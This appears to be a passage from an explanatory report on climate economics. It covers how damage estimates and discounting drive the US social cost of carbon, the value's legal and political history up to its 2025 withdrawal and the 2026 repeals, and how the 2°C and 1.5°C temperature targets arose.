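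Weyant concludes that catastrophic damage makes the carbon price extreme only if governments fail to act. This is only partly reassuring, because the policymaker in Nordhaus's test knows where the threshold is and can stay below it, while Weitzman worried that nobody knows where it is.

Climate scientists have since lowered the estimated probability of very high climate sensitivity. The studies that the IPCC surveyed in 2007 implied roughly a 5 percent chance that sensitivity exceeds 7°C. In 2021 the IPCC judged that sensitivity was very likely between 2 and 5°C. Economists have not comparably narrowed their estimates of the losses that 5°C of warming would cause.

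### What economists have learned from hot years

Economists can compare a country's hot years with its own cooler years. As Metcalf and Stock explain, the weather varies for reasons unrelated to the economy, so this method gives better evidence of cause and effect. Comparing hot countries with cold ones is misleading because they also differ in history, institutions and much else. But comparing years within a country shows less about how people adapt over decades and whether the harm lasts.

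Long-run damage depends heavily on whether warming reduces only the level of output or also its growth rate. Suppose a hotter climate lowers output by 0.2 percent in its first year. The economy stays 0.2 percent smaller than it would have been if only the level is affected, but if growth is affected, it loses another 0.2 percent every year and is 15 percent smaller after 80 years. In DICE, warming reduces only the level. Pindyck expected it to reduce growth, because warming can destroy things permanently and because money spent on sea walls and air conditioning is not available for research or new factories.

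In a 2012 study of 136 countries over 50 years, Melissa Dell, Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken found that a hot year significantly reduced growth in poor countries, with signs that the effect continued for at least ten years. The effect in rich countries was smaller and too imprecise to be sure of. In 2015, Marshall Burke, Solomon Hsiang and Edward Miguel fitted a curve instead of a straight line and found that both rich and poor economies did best at an average temperature of about 13°C. They had only suggestive evidence that the damage to growth was permanent, but they projected it forward to 2100, assuming that economies respond to a lasting change in climate as they do to a passing change in weather.

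Richard Newell, Brian Prest and Steven Sexton then examined how much such results depended on the choice of equation. In a 2021 paper they estimated 800 plausible versions of the relationship between temperature and output and tested how well each predicted data they had held back. The versions with a growth effect gave a much wider range of losses for the end of the century than those with a level effect. Newell and his coauthors concluded that the data did not support a statistically significant effect of temperature on world growth.

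Part of the remaining disagreement arose because teams had used different projections of population and warming, and even different starting temperatures. In *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States*, Kopits, Kraynak and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), put eight studies through one model with the same inputs. For the United States alone, they calculated the loss in 2100 and the harm from a ton emitted in 2030. The table shows five of the eight studies.

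| Study | Effect on growth | US output lost in 2100 | US harm per ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burke and coauthors (2015) | permanent | 16.5% | $1,000 |
| Nath and coauthors (2025) | lasts for years, then fades | 3.4% | $65 |
| Kalkuhl and Wenz (2020) | mostly temporary | 3.4% | $55 |
| Harding and coauthors (2025) | lasts for years, then fades | 1.8% | $38 |
| Newell and coauthors (2021) | temporary | 0.5% | $10 |

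The other three studies gave losses of 0.4 to 0.6 percent. The common inputs removed much of the disagreement. Without the study by Burke and his coauthors, losses ranged from 0.4 to 3.4 percent with the common inputs, compared with 1.6 to 13.8 percent when the studies' own computer code was run for a high-emissions scenario. Some of the reduction reflects lower emissions in the shared projections, but the range also narrowed.

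Burke's result is now an outlier because it treats all of the damage as carrying over from one year to the next, so the total loss never stops growing. In the study by Harding and his coauthors, 85 percent carries over, and a yearly loss of 0.2 percent builds up only until the total reaches 0.2 divided by 0.15, or about 1.3 percent. A small departure from full carryover thus removes most of the projected loss, and economists have theoretical reasons to expect one. Nath and his coauthors argue that countries share technology, so a hot country cannot fall behind the rest of the world forever. They also point out that hot years tend to follow hot years, so part of what looks like a lasting effect of one hot year is really the effect of the next.

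The narrower range does not make the figures correct. Kalkuhl and Wenz find a large loss mainly because they estimate the best temperature for an economy at 5.4°C, compared with about 13°C in several of the other studies. Another prominent study, by Maximilian Kotz and colleagues, projected large lasting losses, but they have since retracted it. All these studies cover only goods and services with a market price, and only kinds of harm that have already occurred, so they leave out large rises in sea level.

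Pezzey objects to the whole method. Between 1950 and 2010, the world's average temperature never changed by more than about 0.3°C from one year to the next. Local temperatures vary more, and economists use that variation to estimate losses at 6 or even 8°C, but they have to assume that a small change in climate has the same effect as an equal change in weather. The long-run loss could be smaller than this assumption implies, because a farmer who loses one harvest to heat may switch crops if every summer is hot. It could also be larger, because a farmer who gets through one dry year on stored water cannot do so for thirty years in a row. Pezzey notes that geologists and astronomers cannot experiment on what they study either, but they can compare many rocks or stars and rely on stable physical laws. Economists have only one world economy to study, and no agreed laws for how people will respond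 to a climate they have never lived in.

His objection is strong for warming of 4°C and above. It is weaker for the next degree or so of warming, because estimating that damage requires less extrapolation and governments will see the results within decades.

### Counting the damage sector by sector

In 2017 the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, recommended against basing the social cost of carbon on these studies of total output. A loss in output cannot be traced to its causes, and it excludes harm that has no market price, above all deaths. The Academies advised the government to use recent research on particular kinds of damage.

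The EPA's 2023 method follows that advice. It uses two models that add up damage by sector, alongside a function based on a survey of earlier studies. The method produced the agency's estimate of about $190 a ton. The first model, GIVE, covers four kinds of harm in each country: deaths from heat and cold, lower yields of staple crops, spending on energy, and deaths and lost property on coasts. The second, DSCIM, works with areas smaller than countries and adds the effect of heat on how much people work. Researchers fit a separate equation for each kind of harm to data on that sector, so a critic who doubts the estimate for maize can replace it without changing the one for deaths.

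Metcalf and Stock had expected progress of this kind. They describe a study of the US East Coast that combined an insurer's records of property values with elevation maps and hurricane tracks to estimate losses from higher seas and stronger storms. No economic theory specifies the result in advance, but researchers can check the basis for every step.

Before these models existed, an article in Resources, published by the think tank Resources for the Future, had argued that Pindyck overstated his case. It pointed out that the older models already incorporated detailed sector studies, including the kind of work Pindyck praised. Pindyck had written that their damage functions had little or nothing to do with that work. His description seems closer to the truth for the 2008 version of DICE, with its two numbers chosen to fit a summary, but it does not fit GIVE or DSCIM.

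The sector method's weakness is that it counts any harm without an equation as zero. Kopits and colleagues offer a way to estimate how much harm this leaves out. In GIVE, a ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2030 does $24 of harm to the United States, but only $2 of that is to market goods and services. The market figure is $4 in DSCIM and $7 in a third model, FrEDI. Studies of total output, which should capture every market loss at once, gave $10 to $65, even without Burke. The sector models therefore appear to miss a large part of the market damage. When Kopits and colleagues took the output studies in which the effect on growth lasts for some years and added deaths from heat and wildfire smoke, the harm was $46 to $99 a ton.

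With sector functions, the arbitrary part is now mainly which damages researchers have managed to count, and less the shape of a curve. The list is still short. Kopits and colleagues mention research on kidney disease, school learning, violent crime, drinking water and outdoor recreation, most of which nobody has yet converted into damage functions.

### Ask experts, or plan for several curves?

Pindyck thought governments should act without waiting for better evidence. He compared cutting emissions to buying insurance, and he mentioned with some sympathy the idea of starting with a carbon tax at the official US estimate, which was $21 or $33 a ton at the time, and adjusting it later. The article in *Resources* cited this as close to an endorsement of the number he had attacked.

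For the longer run, Pindyck proposed replacing the models with expert estimates of catastrophe. He argued that Cold War analysts had no data on nuclear war between the superpowers, but could still discuss plausible probabilities and consequences well enough to judge arms control treaties. In the procedure he set out for climate in 2015, experts would consider what might happen in, say, 50 years without cuts in emissions. In his example, there is a 20 percent chance that output falls by 10 percent, a 10 percent chance that it falls by 30 percent, and a 5 percent chance that it falls by half. The experts would also estimate how many tons of emissions cuts it would take to rule out these outcomes. Dividing the present value of the avoided losses by that number of tons gives a rough social cost of carbon.

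His probabilities imply an expected loss of 7.5 percent of output. Converting that loss into a price requires assumptions that he leaves open. Suppose world output is $140 trillion, the loss is permanent once it begins, and the discount rate exceeds growth by two percentage points. The expected loss then has a present value of about $190 trillion. If avoiding it takes cuts of 30 billion tons a year for 50 years, the price is about $130 a ton. If the discount rate exceeds growth by only one point, the price is about $425 a ton. Halving the experts' probabilities would halve either price.

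Anyone can follow this calculation, which is its main advantage over a model with hundreds of equations. But the discount rate matters as much as before, and the result is proportional to probabilities that are based on opinion. The result is also an average over a whole program of emissions cuts, while a carbon tax should reflect the harm from one more ton.

Metcalf and Stock doubted that a panel of experts would be transparent or free of politics, since governments usually choose the members to represent a range of views. They also thought that courts would reject a panel barred from using integrated assessment models. The second objection does not apply to Pindyck's proposal, because he would let experts base their opinions on such models. Weyant raises the more serious problem that experts with the same training, and sometimes the same mentors, do not provide independent estimates, and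 that researchers had barely begun to test how well climate experts judge probabilities.

Some models already relied on expert opinion. Weyant reports that potential catastrophes accounted for about 70 percent of the damage at 2.5°C in both DICE and PAGE, and that the figure in DICE came from a survey. So Pindyck was wrong to say that the models ignored catastrophe, but right that their results depended on someone's opinion of it. FUND left catastrophe out, which was one reason for the large differences between the models. Weyant attributes these differences mainly to the damage functions. When a US government group ran all three models with the same economic projections, range of climate sensitivity and discount rate of 3 percent, the social cost of carbon for 2015 was $17 in FUND, $31 in DICE and $59 in PAGE.

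A policymaker can also refuse to choose one damage function. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, built 100 models by combining five damage functions with different projections of society, the climate and the cost of cutting emissions. The damage functions came from DICE-2023, GIVE, Burke, and Howard and Sterner, who supplied two. The researchers found the best policy for each model, then tried every policy in every model. A policy's regret is how far it falls short of the best policy for the model that turns out to be true. They looked for the policy with the smallest maximum regret across the models.

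That policy eliminates emissions by 2050 and limits warming to an average peak of 2.2°C. Maximizing expected welfare, with all 100 models treated as equally likely, eliminates emissions nearly thirty years later. The policies differ because emitting 500 billion tons of carbon too much (about 1,800 billion tons of carbon dioxide) caused on average four times as much regret as emitting the same amount too little, and fifteen times as much in the worst cases.

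The method does not require researchers to say how likely each damage function is, but they still have to choose which ones to include. The largest regrets occur in the models with Burke's function, in which warming permanently reduces growth. That function is the extreme outlier in the comparison by Kopits and colleagues, which shares three authors with this paper. Excluding it for that reason would remove the main source of pressure for rapid cuts, but including it would let the least supported of the five curves determine the policy.

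## How did the US government use the social cost of carbon, and why did it stop?

In 2006, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) set new fuel economy standards for pickups, SUVs and other light trucks. Its analysts started from the manufacturers' own plans and added fuel-saving technology to each fleet until the next improvement would have cost as much as it was worth. They counted the fuel saved as a benefit and also put money values on energy security, noise, congestion and air pollutants other than carbon dioxide. They gave carbon dioxide no value, arguing that published estimates of its harm varied too widely.

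States, cities and environmental groups sued. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA* (2008), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that leaving carbon dioxide out was arbitrary. The agency's lawyer had admitted at the hearing that published values started at about 80 cents a ton, so the judges concluded that the true value was "certainly not zero". They saw no difference between assigning no value to carbon, as the lawyer insisted the agency had done, and assigning it a value of zero.

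They also pointed out that the agency had priced other benefits that were just as uncertain. A National Academy of Sciences committee, whose work the agency used elsewhere in its analysis, had settled on a value of $13.60 a ton despite the wide range of estimates. One group estimated that using this value could have raised the 2011 standard by 0.4 to 1.1 miles per gallon, while the agency was raising the standard by only 1.5 over three years.

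The judges agreed with NHTSA that the fuel economy law neither required nor prohibited setting standards by cost-benefit analysis. But they held that an agency that chose this method could not put "a thumb on the scale" by leaving out a major benefit. They sent the rule back and told NHTSA to include a value for that benefit, without specifying what the value should be.

### How the working group arrived at $21

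EPA began using a social cost of carbon after this ruling, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). In 2009, the Obama administration convened an Interagency Working Group to give all agencies one set of values.

The group used DICE, FUND and PAGE, and left each model's damage function unchanged. It gave all three models the same range of climate sensitivity and the same five paths for population, income and emissions. Four of the paths came from process-based models run without new climate policy, and the fifth assumed that governments would limit greenhouse gases. For each combination of model and path, the group ran 10,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. It discounted the results at fixed rates of 2.5, 3 and 5 percent. For each rate, it averaged the 150,000 estimates, giving every model and path equal weight.

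In 2010 the group published four values for a ton emitted that year, in 2007 dollars. The averages were $5 at a discount rate of 5 percent, $21 at 3 percent and $35 at 2.5 percent. The fourth value, $65, was the 95th percentile at 3 percent, included to represent unusually high damage. The group treated $21 as the central value, and it became the official price in most public discussion.

Giving the models equal weight was a compromise, since nobody had shown that they were equally reliable. When the group later ran updated versions at a 3 percent discount rate, the estimates for a ton emitted in 2015 averaged about $36. FUND's estimate was far below the average and PAGE's was far above it, so dropping PAGE would have lowered the average to $24 and dropping FUND would have raised it to $45. The group also simplified by applying the same three discount rates to every growth path, although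 under the Ramsey formula the rate should be higher when growth is faster. In 2017, the National Academies recommended a new approach to discounting, partly because existing federal guidance did not deal adequately with very long periods or with uncertainty about the rate.

### From $21 to $190

The government changed the value four times between 2010 and 2023. The table gives the central value for each period, or the range if there was no central value.

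| Year | Value per ton | Discount rate | Harm counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $21 | 3% | worldwide |
| 2013 | $33 | 3% | worldwide |
| 2019 | $1 to $8 | 7% and 3% | US only |
| 2021 | $51 | 3% | worldwide |
| 2023 | $190 | 2% | worldwide |

The increase in 2013 came entirely from newer versions of the three models. The working group kept the same discount rates, paths and range of climate sensitivity. DICE and PAGE now calculated damage from sea level rise separately, for example, and PAGE assumed that people would adapt less successfully. For a ton emitted in 2010, the average at a 3 percent discount rate rose from $21 to $33. Two rounds of small technical corrections then lowered it to $31 by 2015.

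In 2017 President Trump disbanded the group and withdrew its estimates. EPA calculated new ones with similar models and assumptions but counted only harm within the United States. The 2019 values in the table come from a rule on power plant emissions, in which EPA used $8 at a discount rate of 3 percent and $1 at 7 percent. At 3 percent, the group's worldwide estimate would have been between $50 and $60 in the same dollars. The values fell because of these two choices, not because of new evidence about climate damage. Counting only domestic harm removed about six-sevenths of the value, and the higher discount rate removed most of the rest.

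Supporters of counting only domestic harm argue that American households and companies pay for US regulations, so the benefits should go to Americans too. Supporters of the worldwide value reply that harm abroad also affects Americans, and that other countries are more likely to cut emissions if the United States does. To illustrate the second point, suppose ten equal countries each suffer a tenth of the $50 of harm that any ton causes, and each can prevent a ton for $20. A country that counts only its own harm sees a benefit of $5 and does nothing. If all ten prevent a ton, each pays $20 and avoids $50 of harm. This argument depends on other countries responding, and critics of the worldwide value doubt that they will.

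The Biden administration restored the group in 2021, and its central value became $51. This was the old worldwide estimate, adjusted for inflation and given for a ton emitted in 2020 instead of 2010.

EPA based its 2023 estimate of $190 on new projections, the new damage functions that count harm sector by sector, and a lower discount rate. At a constant discount rate of 2.5 percent, the value for a ton emitted in 2030 rose 57 percent, from $89 in the 2021 estimate to $140 in the 2023 estimate. The central value almost quadrupled over the same period. The new projections and damage functions therefore multiplied it by about 1.6, and lowering the discount rate from 3 percent to 2 percent multiplied it by about 2.4. This split is approximate because EPA also began varying the discount rate with economic growth.

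Some evidence also supported the lower rate. The White House budget office had based its 3 percent rate on returns from government bonds in the decades before 2003, and bond returns had since fallen. In 2023 the office used newer data and recommended 2 percent for long-term effects.

These revisions could reverse a decision. Ignoring inflation, a rule that cost $30 per ton of emissions prevented would have failed a cost-benefit test in 2010 and passed in 2013 because the models had changed. It would then have failed in 2019 and passed again in 2021 for other reasons.

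### Did the value change any rules?

For the first few years, the official value seems to have made little difference. The economists Robert Hahn and Robert Ritz examined major federal regulations issued since 2008 and reported in 2015 that including the value generally did not change whether a rule looked better than the status quo. Many of the rules saved enough energy to cover their costs without it.

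The value matters more when most of a rule's benefits are climate benefits. In 2016, the Bureau of Land Management required oil and gas companies on public land to waste less methane. It valued the methane with a related estimate, the social cost of methane, and found that the rule's benefits exceeded its costs. Under the next president, the bureau counted only domestic climate harm and found that the costs exceeded the benefits. It repealed most of the rule in September 2018, according to Harvard Law School's Environmental and Energy Law Program (Harvard EELP).

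In July 2020 a federal judge in California struck down the repeal, in part because the bureau had not justified its domestic-only estimate. In October a federal judge in Wyoming struck down the original rule, finding that the bureau had exceeded its powers by regulating air pollution. He noted that the rule had a net benefit only if one counted its effects on the global climate.

Unlike the Wyoming court, a higher court had earlier accepted the worldwide value. In 2014 the Department of Energy set efficiency standards for commercial refrigerators, justified partly by the working group's figures. Zero Zone, which makes refrigerated display cases, challenged the standards together with industry associations. In *Zero Zone v. Department of Energy* (2016), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, upheld them. The judges had no doubt that the department could consider the social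 cost of carbon. They also accepted the department's argument that it could compare national costs with worldwide benefits because carbon dioxide emitted in the United States affects the climate everywhere. The department had explained its choice and answered its critics, which was enough for the judges to uphold its analysis without deciding that the models were correct.

After the Biden administration restored the value in 2021, two groups of Republican-led states asked the courts to stop agencies from using it. A judge in Louisiana ordered them to stop in February 2022, but an appeals court suspended the order within weeks. By April 2023, appeals courts had rejected both challenges because the states could not show that the value itself had injured them. The states would have to wait until an agency used the value in a particular rule and then challenge that rule.

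The courts thus let agencies use the social cost of carbon as one input to a decision, as long as the agencies gave reasons. None of these cases made the value a permanent legal requirement, and Congress never wrote it into statute, so a president could withdraw it by executive order.

### The order and the memo

President Trump signed Executive Order 14154 on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. It disbanded the working group again and withdrew its estimates. The order described the calculation as politicized and poorly grounded in science, and directed EPA to consider eliminating it from federal decisions.

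Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, issued the instructions to agencies on May 5 in a budget office memo, M-25-27. The memo, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025), told agencies to consider greenhouse gases only where a statute plainly requires it, and then to do the minimum. If a court ruling obliges them to calculate a change in emissions, they should report it without putting a money value on the harm. Clark expected the cases in which an agency would need a money value to be "few to none". The memo ended the use of the $190 value, as Chemnick (2025) reported in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*. Later that month, the White House Council on Environmental Quality (2025), in *Withdrawal of National Environmental Policy Act Guidance on Consideration of Greenhouse Gas*, also withdrew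 its advice to use such values in environmental reviews.

Clark said he knew of no Supreme Court decision requiring agencies to put a money value on emissions. If an appeals court had found such a duty in a statute, he said, the agency should ask the Department of Justice about "nonacquiescence", the practice of obeying a ruling in that case without accepting it as a precedent elsewhere. The 2008 decision remains a precedent in the western states, but another court could decide differently.

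The administration's guidance contains a tension. The executive order directs agencies to follow the budget office's 2003 instructions on cost-benefit analysis, which require them to put costs and benefits in money terms whenever possible. The Ninth Circuit had cited that requirement against NHTSA in 2008.

### Is no value the same as zero?

Clark argues mainly that the uncertainties are too great. He lists eight, including future population, economic growth, technology, the economic effects of warming and the discount rate. He argues that when an agency compares a highly uncertain dollar figure with costs it can measure much better, it misleads the public and makes bad decisions.

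Much of this is a fair description of the models. The discount rate alone can change the price in DICE-2023 fifteenfold, so an official who wants a particular answer can often find a respectable rate that produces it. Critics have some reason to suspect that officials did this, since the largest changes in the official value followed changes of president.

The first item on Clark's list, whether and how far greenhouse gas emissions are changing the climate, is much weaker. The IPCC concluded in 2021 that human influence had unequivocally warmed the planet, so this uncertainty is far smaller than the uncertainty about damage.

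Large uncertainty about the harm from emissions is not enough reason for an agency to leave it out. Suppose officials think a ton of emissions is equally likely to do no harm, $50 of harm or $190 of harm. The average is $80, so a rule that prevents emissions for $30 a ton has an expected gain of $50 a ton. If the rule had no other benefits, an agency that left the harm out of its analysis would reject it, just as if officials were certain the harm was zero. Zero would be a reasonable average only if warming were about as likely to help people as to hurt them, and few published estimates support that.

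Environmental groups made the same objection when EPA stopped putting money values on deaths and illness from ordinary air pollution. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Trump EPA Rule Places No Value on Americans’ Health and Well-Being* argues that calling those harms too uncertain to estimate effectively gives them no value.

Compliance costs are uncertain too. EPA says its 2026 repeal of vehicle standards will save Americans more than $1.3 trillion, but that figure depends on what cars, batteries and fuel will cost for decades, which nobody can measure today. The repeal produced a net benefit in three of the four scenarios EPA modeled, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026). EPA thus dealt with uncertain costs by calculating a range, as the working group had done with climate harm.

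Clark's argument is stronger against a single precise-looking value than against any attempt to weigh the harm. An agency can use a break-even analysis instead of giving a single value or leaving it blank, and the 2003 instructions recommend this for benefits that are hard to price. For the rule that costs $30 a ton, the agency would state that the rule pays off if a ton does at least $30 of harm. Officials would then have to say openly whether they believed it does. The method works well when the break-even value is very low or very high. At $100 a ton, officials would still face the same disagreement about damage and discounting, but readers could see that the decision depended on that disagreement.

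Pindyck criticized the models as harshly as the memo did, but he drew the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty and was sympathetic to using the official estimate as a starting point for a carbon tax. Britain had also lost confidence in pricing carbon by the damage it causes, but in 2009 it switched to basing its carbon prices on its emissions targets.

### The repeals of 2026

Withdrawing the social cost of carbon did not cancel any regulation. To cancel its climate rules, EPA targeted their legal basis. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to regulate a pollutant from new vehicles once its administrator judges that vehicles contribute to the pollutant and that it may reasonably be expected to endanger public health or welfare. EPA made this judgment about greenhouse gases in 2009, in what became known as the endangerment finding.

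The finding triggered a duty to act, but it had no numerical threshold, and EPA did not base it on a cost-benefit model. The agency relied mainly on three broad scientific assessments, including the IPCC's, and on its calculation that US vehicles produced about 4 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions.

On February 18, 2026, EPA published a final rule repealing the finding and all greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. In its 2025 proposal, EPA had argued, among other things, that climate science was too uncertain to support the finding. Kranz, Jenks and Dewey (2026) point out in *Eliminating the Foundation* that EPA dropped that argument from the final rule. EPA argued instead that the Clean Air Act covers only pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure. It also argued that emissions from new US vehicles are too small to matter, and that regulating them is costly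 and futile.

The argument about small emissions conflicts with the reasoning behind a social cost of carbon. At $51 a ton, a billion tons do $51 billion of harm, whether they make up 2 percent or 50 percent of world emissions. EPA's claim also depends on an estimate of how much difference the vehicles make. The states and groups challenging the repeal complain that EPA replaced this analysis after the public comment period and used previously undisclosed methods and data. Menton (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, quotes their July 29 motion for a 30-day pause in the case and dismisses the complaint as trivial.

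The repeal took effect on April 20, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Regulatory Reset EPA Rescinds 2009 Endangerment Finding Repeals Greenhouse Gas Vehicle Standards*. Health and environmental groups, 24 states and several cities and counties have challenged it in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. By mid-August the court had not set a schedule for the main arguments, a delay criticized in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a blog that opposes climate regulation.

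On September 14, 2026, EPA also signed a repeal of most of the 2024 carbon standards for power plants, including the requirements for existing coal plants and the carbon capture requirements for certain new gas plants. EPA's *Greenhouse Gas Standards and Guidelines for Fossil Fuel-Fired Power Plants* lists a second proposal from the same day, which would rescind the agency's greenhouse gas findings for power plants. EPA expects to complete the rescission in 2027, and it could prevent later administrations from setting new limits, according to Associated Press' *States and cities sue over Trump's EPA eliminating rule that limits emissions* (2026).

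Twenty-one states and several cities challenged the power plant repeal on October 1. Jones (2026) reported in *Power Plant Emissions Repeal Faces States* that the repeal was due to take effect on November 16 and that the court had not ruled on its legality by early November.

EPA estimates that the power plant repeal would save the industry more than $300 billion. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, a series of analyses that do price climate harm, estimates that the repeal could instead cause a net loss of about $1.5 trillion, and that repealing car standards could cause one of more than $800 billion. For power plants, Resources for the Future estimates that the health benefits lost to dirtier air are worth more than twice the savings EPA claims. If that is right, the power plant repeal would fail a cost-benefit test even with carbon dioxide valued at zero.

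A future president could restore the $190 value as quickly as President Trump withdrew it, but the repeals may be much harder to undo. Harvard EELP explains that if the courts agree that the Clean Air Act gives EPA no authority over greenhouse gases, later administrations will not be able to use the act to limit them. The value would then apply mainly to rules under other laws, such as the energy law that authorizes the truck and refrigerator standards.

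### The states

Several states wrote a social cost of carbon into their planning, mostly for electricity, before the federal government dropped it. The executive order binds federal agencies and does not repeal state law. Washington's 2019 clean energy law requires utilities to include the harm from emissions when they compare power sources. It specifies values from a table the working group published in 2016, at a discount rate of 2.5 percent. In 2023 Minnesota's legislature told the state's utility regulator to adopt EPA's new, higher estimates. New York's climate law required the state's environment department to set a value, and the department publishes guidance with a central discount rate of 2 percent.

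## Did the models set the temperature targets?

While US agencies were revising the price of a ton of carbon dioxide, most governments were organizing their climate policy around a temperature limit. The best-known limit, 2°C, is older than any cost-benefit model of the climate. Nordhaus suggested it in passing about fifteen years before he built DICE, and for decades afterward the policies he calculated to be best allowed more than 2°C of warming.

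### From a rough guess to a treaty

In *Can We Control Carbon Dioxide?* (1975), Nordhaus needed a limit for his early energy model and knew of no earlier proposal. He argued that people should keep the climate within its natural range, and that warming of more than 2 or 3°C above the temperature at the time would make the planet hotter than it had been in the last several hundred thousand years. In his model, he limited the carbon dioxide concentration to a doubling, which he expected to warm the planet by 0.6 to 2.4°C. He called this way of setting standards "deeply unsatisfactory" and described his figures as rough guesses.

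*Three Views of Two Degrees* (Jaeger and Jaeger, 2010) says the remark had little influence for over a decade. In 1990, a report for an international advisory group named 2°C as an upper limit, beyond which the risk of grave damage to ecosystems would rise rapidly. As Carbon Brief's *Two degrees* (2014) points out, the same report warned that warming above 1°C might set off rapid and unpredictable changes, so the report did not treat 2°C as safe.

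The German Advisory Council on Global Change derived the 2°C figure in 1995. It took the world's average temperature in the warmest period of the last 800,000 years or so, about 16.1°C, and added a margin of 0.5°C to get a highest tolerable temperature of 16.6°C. That was 1.3°C above the average at the time, 15.3°C. Adding the 0.7°C of warming that had already happened gives 2°C above the pre-industrial level. With no margin, the calculation would have given 1.5°C, and with a one-degree margin, 2.5°C. Climatica's *1.5 and 2°C* quotes the council's two aims as "preservation of Creation" and "prevention of excessive costs". Costs were part of the council's reasoning, but the 2°C figure came from the climate record. Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, a physicist on the council, helped persuade Angela Merkel, then Germany's environment minister.

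In June 1996, the European Union's environment ministers adopted the 2°C limit. They also said that emissions cuts should aim to keep the carbon dioxide concentration below 550 parts per million, according to the text quoted by Hare (2008). That is almost double the pre-industrial concentration, and scientists now expect a doubling to cause about 3°C of warming eventually. A concentration of 550 parts per million would therefore keep warming within the limit only if the climate is less sensitive than current estimates suggest.

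In 2005 the ministers repeated the limit and claimed that its benefits outweighed its costs. They cited IPCC figures showing that 2.5°C of warming could cost 1.5 to 2 percent of world output, while cutting emissions would slow growth by an average of only 0.003 percent a year. Jaeger and Jaeger explain why these figures do not support 2°C in particular. A policy whose benefits exceed its costs is better than doing nothing, but another limit may be better still. Finding the best one requires comparing the costs and benefits of each further tightening. On their rough reading of the ministers' figures, moving from 2.5 to 2°C would save about 0.5 percent of output in 2100 and cost about 0.07 percent. The best limit would then be 1°C or lower, though discounting could raise it again to the levels Nordhaus calculated.

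At the Copenhagen conference in 2009, world leaders recognized "the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2°C. The IPCC had never endorsed that limit. According to Jaeger and Jaeger, politicians thought they were following science, while scientists treated the limit as a political matter. The Copenhagen text was not legally binding. A year later, in Cancún, governments formally agreed to the limit.

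Small island states had long campaigned for 1.5°C because rising seas threatened their land, and the 2015 Paris Agreement added that figure as a further aim. Governments asked the IPCC to study the effects of 1.5°C only when they adopted the agreement, so its report, the most thorough comparison with 2°C, appeared three years after the aim was set. The IPCC found, for example, that 70 to 90 percent of coral reefs would disappear at 1.5°C and more than 99 percent at 2°C. *The Economics of Immense Risk, Urgent Action and Radical Change* (Stern, Stiglitz and Taylor, 2021) credits the report with persuading many governments to concentrate on 1.5°C.

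A physical threshold at 2°C would have justified the limit without any cost-benefit model. Jaeger and Jaeger examined the best-known candidate, a breakdown of the Atlantic current that warms northern Europe. Simulations suggested that the current would survive warming of up to 2.5°C, and expert estimates of the chance of a breakdown this century ranged from 0 to 80 percent. Research on ancient sea levels, however, seemed to call for a limit well below 2°C. Jaeger and Jaeger conclude that 2°C is most useful as a focal point, a solution people settle on because each expects the others to choose it. Many European cities have a speed limit of 50 kilometers an hour for similar reasons. A limit of 47 or 53 would be about as safe, but drivers need a single number that everyone knows. Jaeger and Jaeger accept that governments may revise the temperature limit as they gain experience.

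### The calculated optimum falls

No step from 1975 to Paris relied on a cost-benefit model that had identified 2°C as the best limit. In a 2000 book, Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer calculated a best path on which warming passes 2°C toward the end of this century and continues to rise. Later revisions at first raised the optimum. *Paris Climate Agreement passes the cost-benefit test* reports that it was 0.2°C higher in DICE-2016 than in DICE-2013.

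In *Climate economics support for the UN climate targets*, Hänsel, Drupp and colleagues give the DICE-2016 optimum as 3.5°C in 2100, then update the model's inputs step by step.

| Change, added to those above it | Best warming in 2100 |
|---|---|
| DICE-2016 as published | 3.5°C |
| Newer carbon and temperature modules | just under 3°C |
| Higher damage function | 2.2°C |
| Experts' views on discounting | 2.0°C or 1.7°C |
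| Lower emissions of methane and other gases | 1.8°C or 1.5°C |

Hänsel and colleagues first corrected the carbon module, which kept too much carbon in the air because Nordhaus had fitted it to much higher total emissions than the Paris limits allow. The error made low temperatures look harder to reach than they are. The second change was to use a damage function from Howard and Sterner's survey, which raised the loss at 3°C from 2.1 to 6.7 percent of output.

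The discounting values came from a survey of 173 experts. Running the model with each expert's preferred values and taking the median temperature gives 2.0°C. Running it once with the median of each parameter gives 1.7°C. If consumption per person grows by 2 percent a year, those median parameters imply a discount rate of 2.5 percent, compared with 4.4 percent for DICE-2016's. With all the updates in place, about three-quarters of the experts' choices led to an optimum consistent with 2°C, and about a third led to one consistent with 1.5°C.

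Barrage and Nordhaus arrived at 2.6°C with DICE-2023. They almost doubled the damage function, replaced the carbon module and allowed policy to reduce methane and other gases along with carbon dioxide. In their 2023 draft, they left it to later work to measure how much each change contributed. They also renamed the best policy from "optimal" to "cost-benefit optimal", to make clear that it depends on putting a money value on harm and differs from policies based on precaution.

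*New damage curves and multimodel analysis suggest lower optimal temperature* (van der Wijst, Bosello and colleagues, 2023) put the same new damage functions into three models and found that the optimal warming in 2100 was about 1.9°C in all of them. The models were MIMOSA, which is small, and the process-based WITCH and REMIND, which could then also account for climate damage. The functions combine results from nine models of physical effects, including lower crop yields, river floods and rising seas. With about 3°C of warming in 2100, the loss was 10 to 12 percent of output, more than three times the DICE-2023 figure, even though the functions left out health, biodiversity and tipping points.

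That agreement depends on the shared damage functions. The optimum rose to 2.8–3.1°C with damages at the low end of their range and fell to 1.5–1.7°C with damages at the high end. Changing the rate of pure time preference from 0.1 to 3 percent moved the optimum by only about 0.7°C, half as much as varying damages did. In DICE-2023, discounting affected the carbon price much more than tripling the damage function did. These findings are compatible because they concern different quantities and ranges, but a modeler who reports only one can mislead readers about which assumption matters more.

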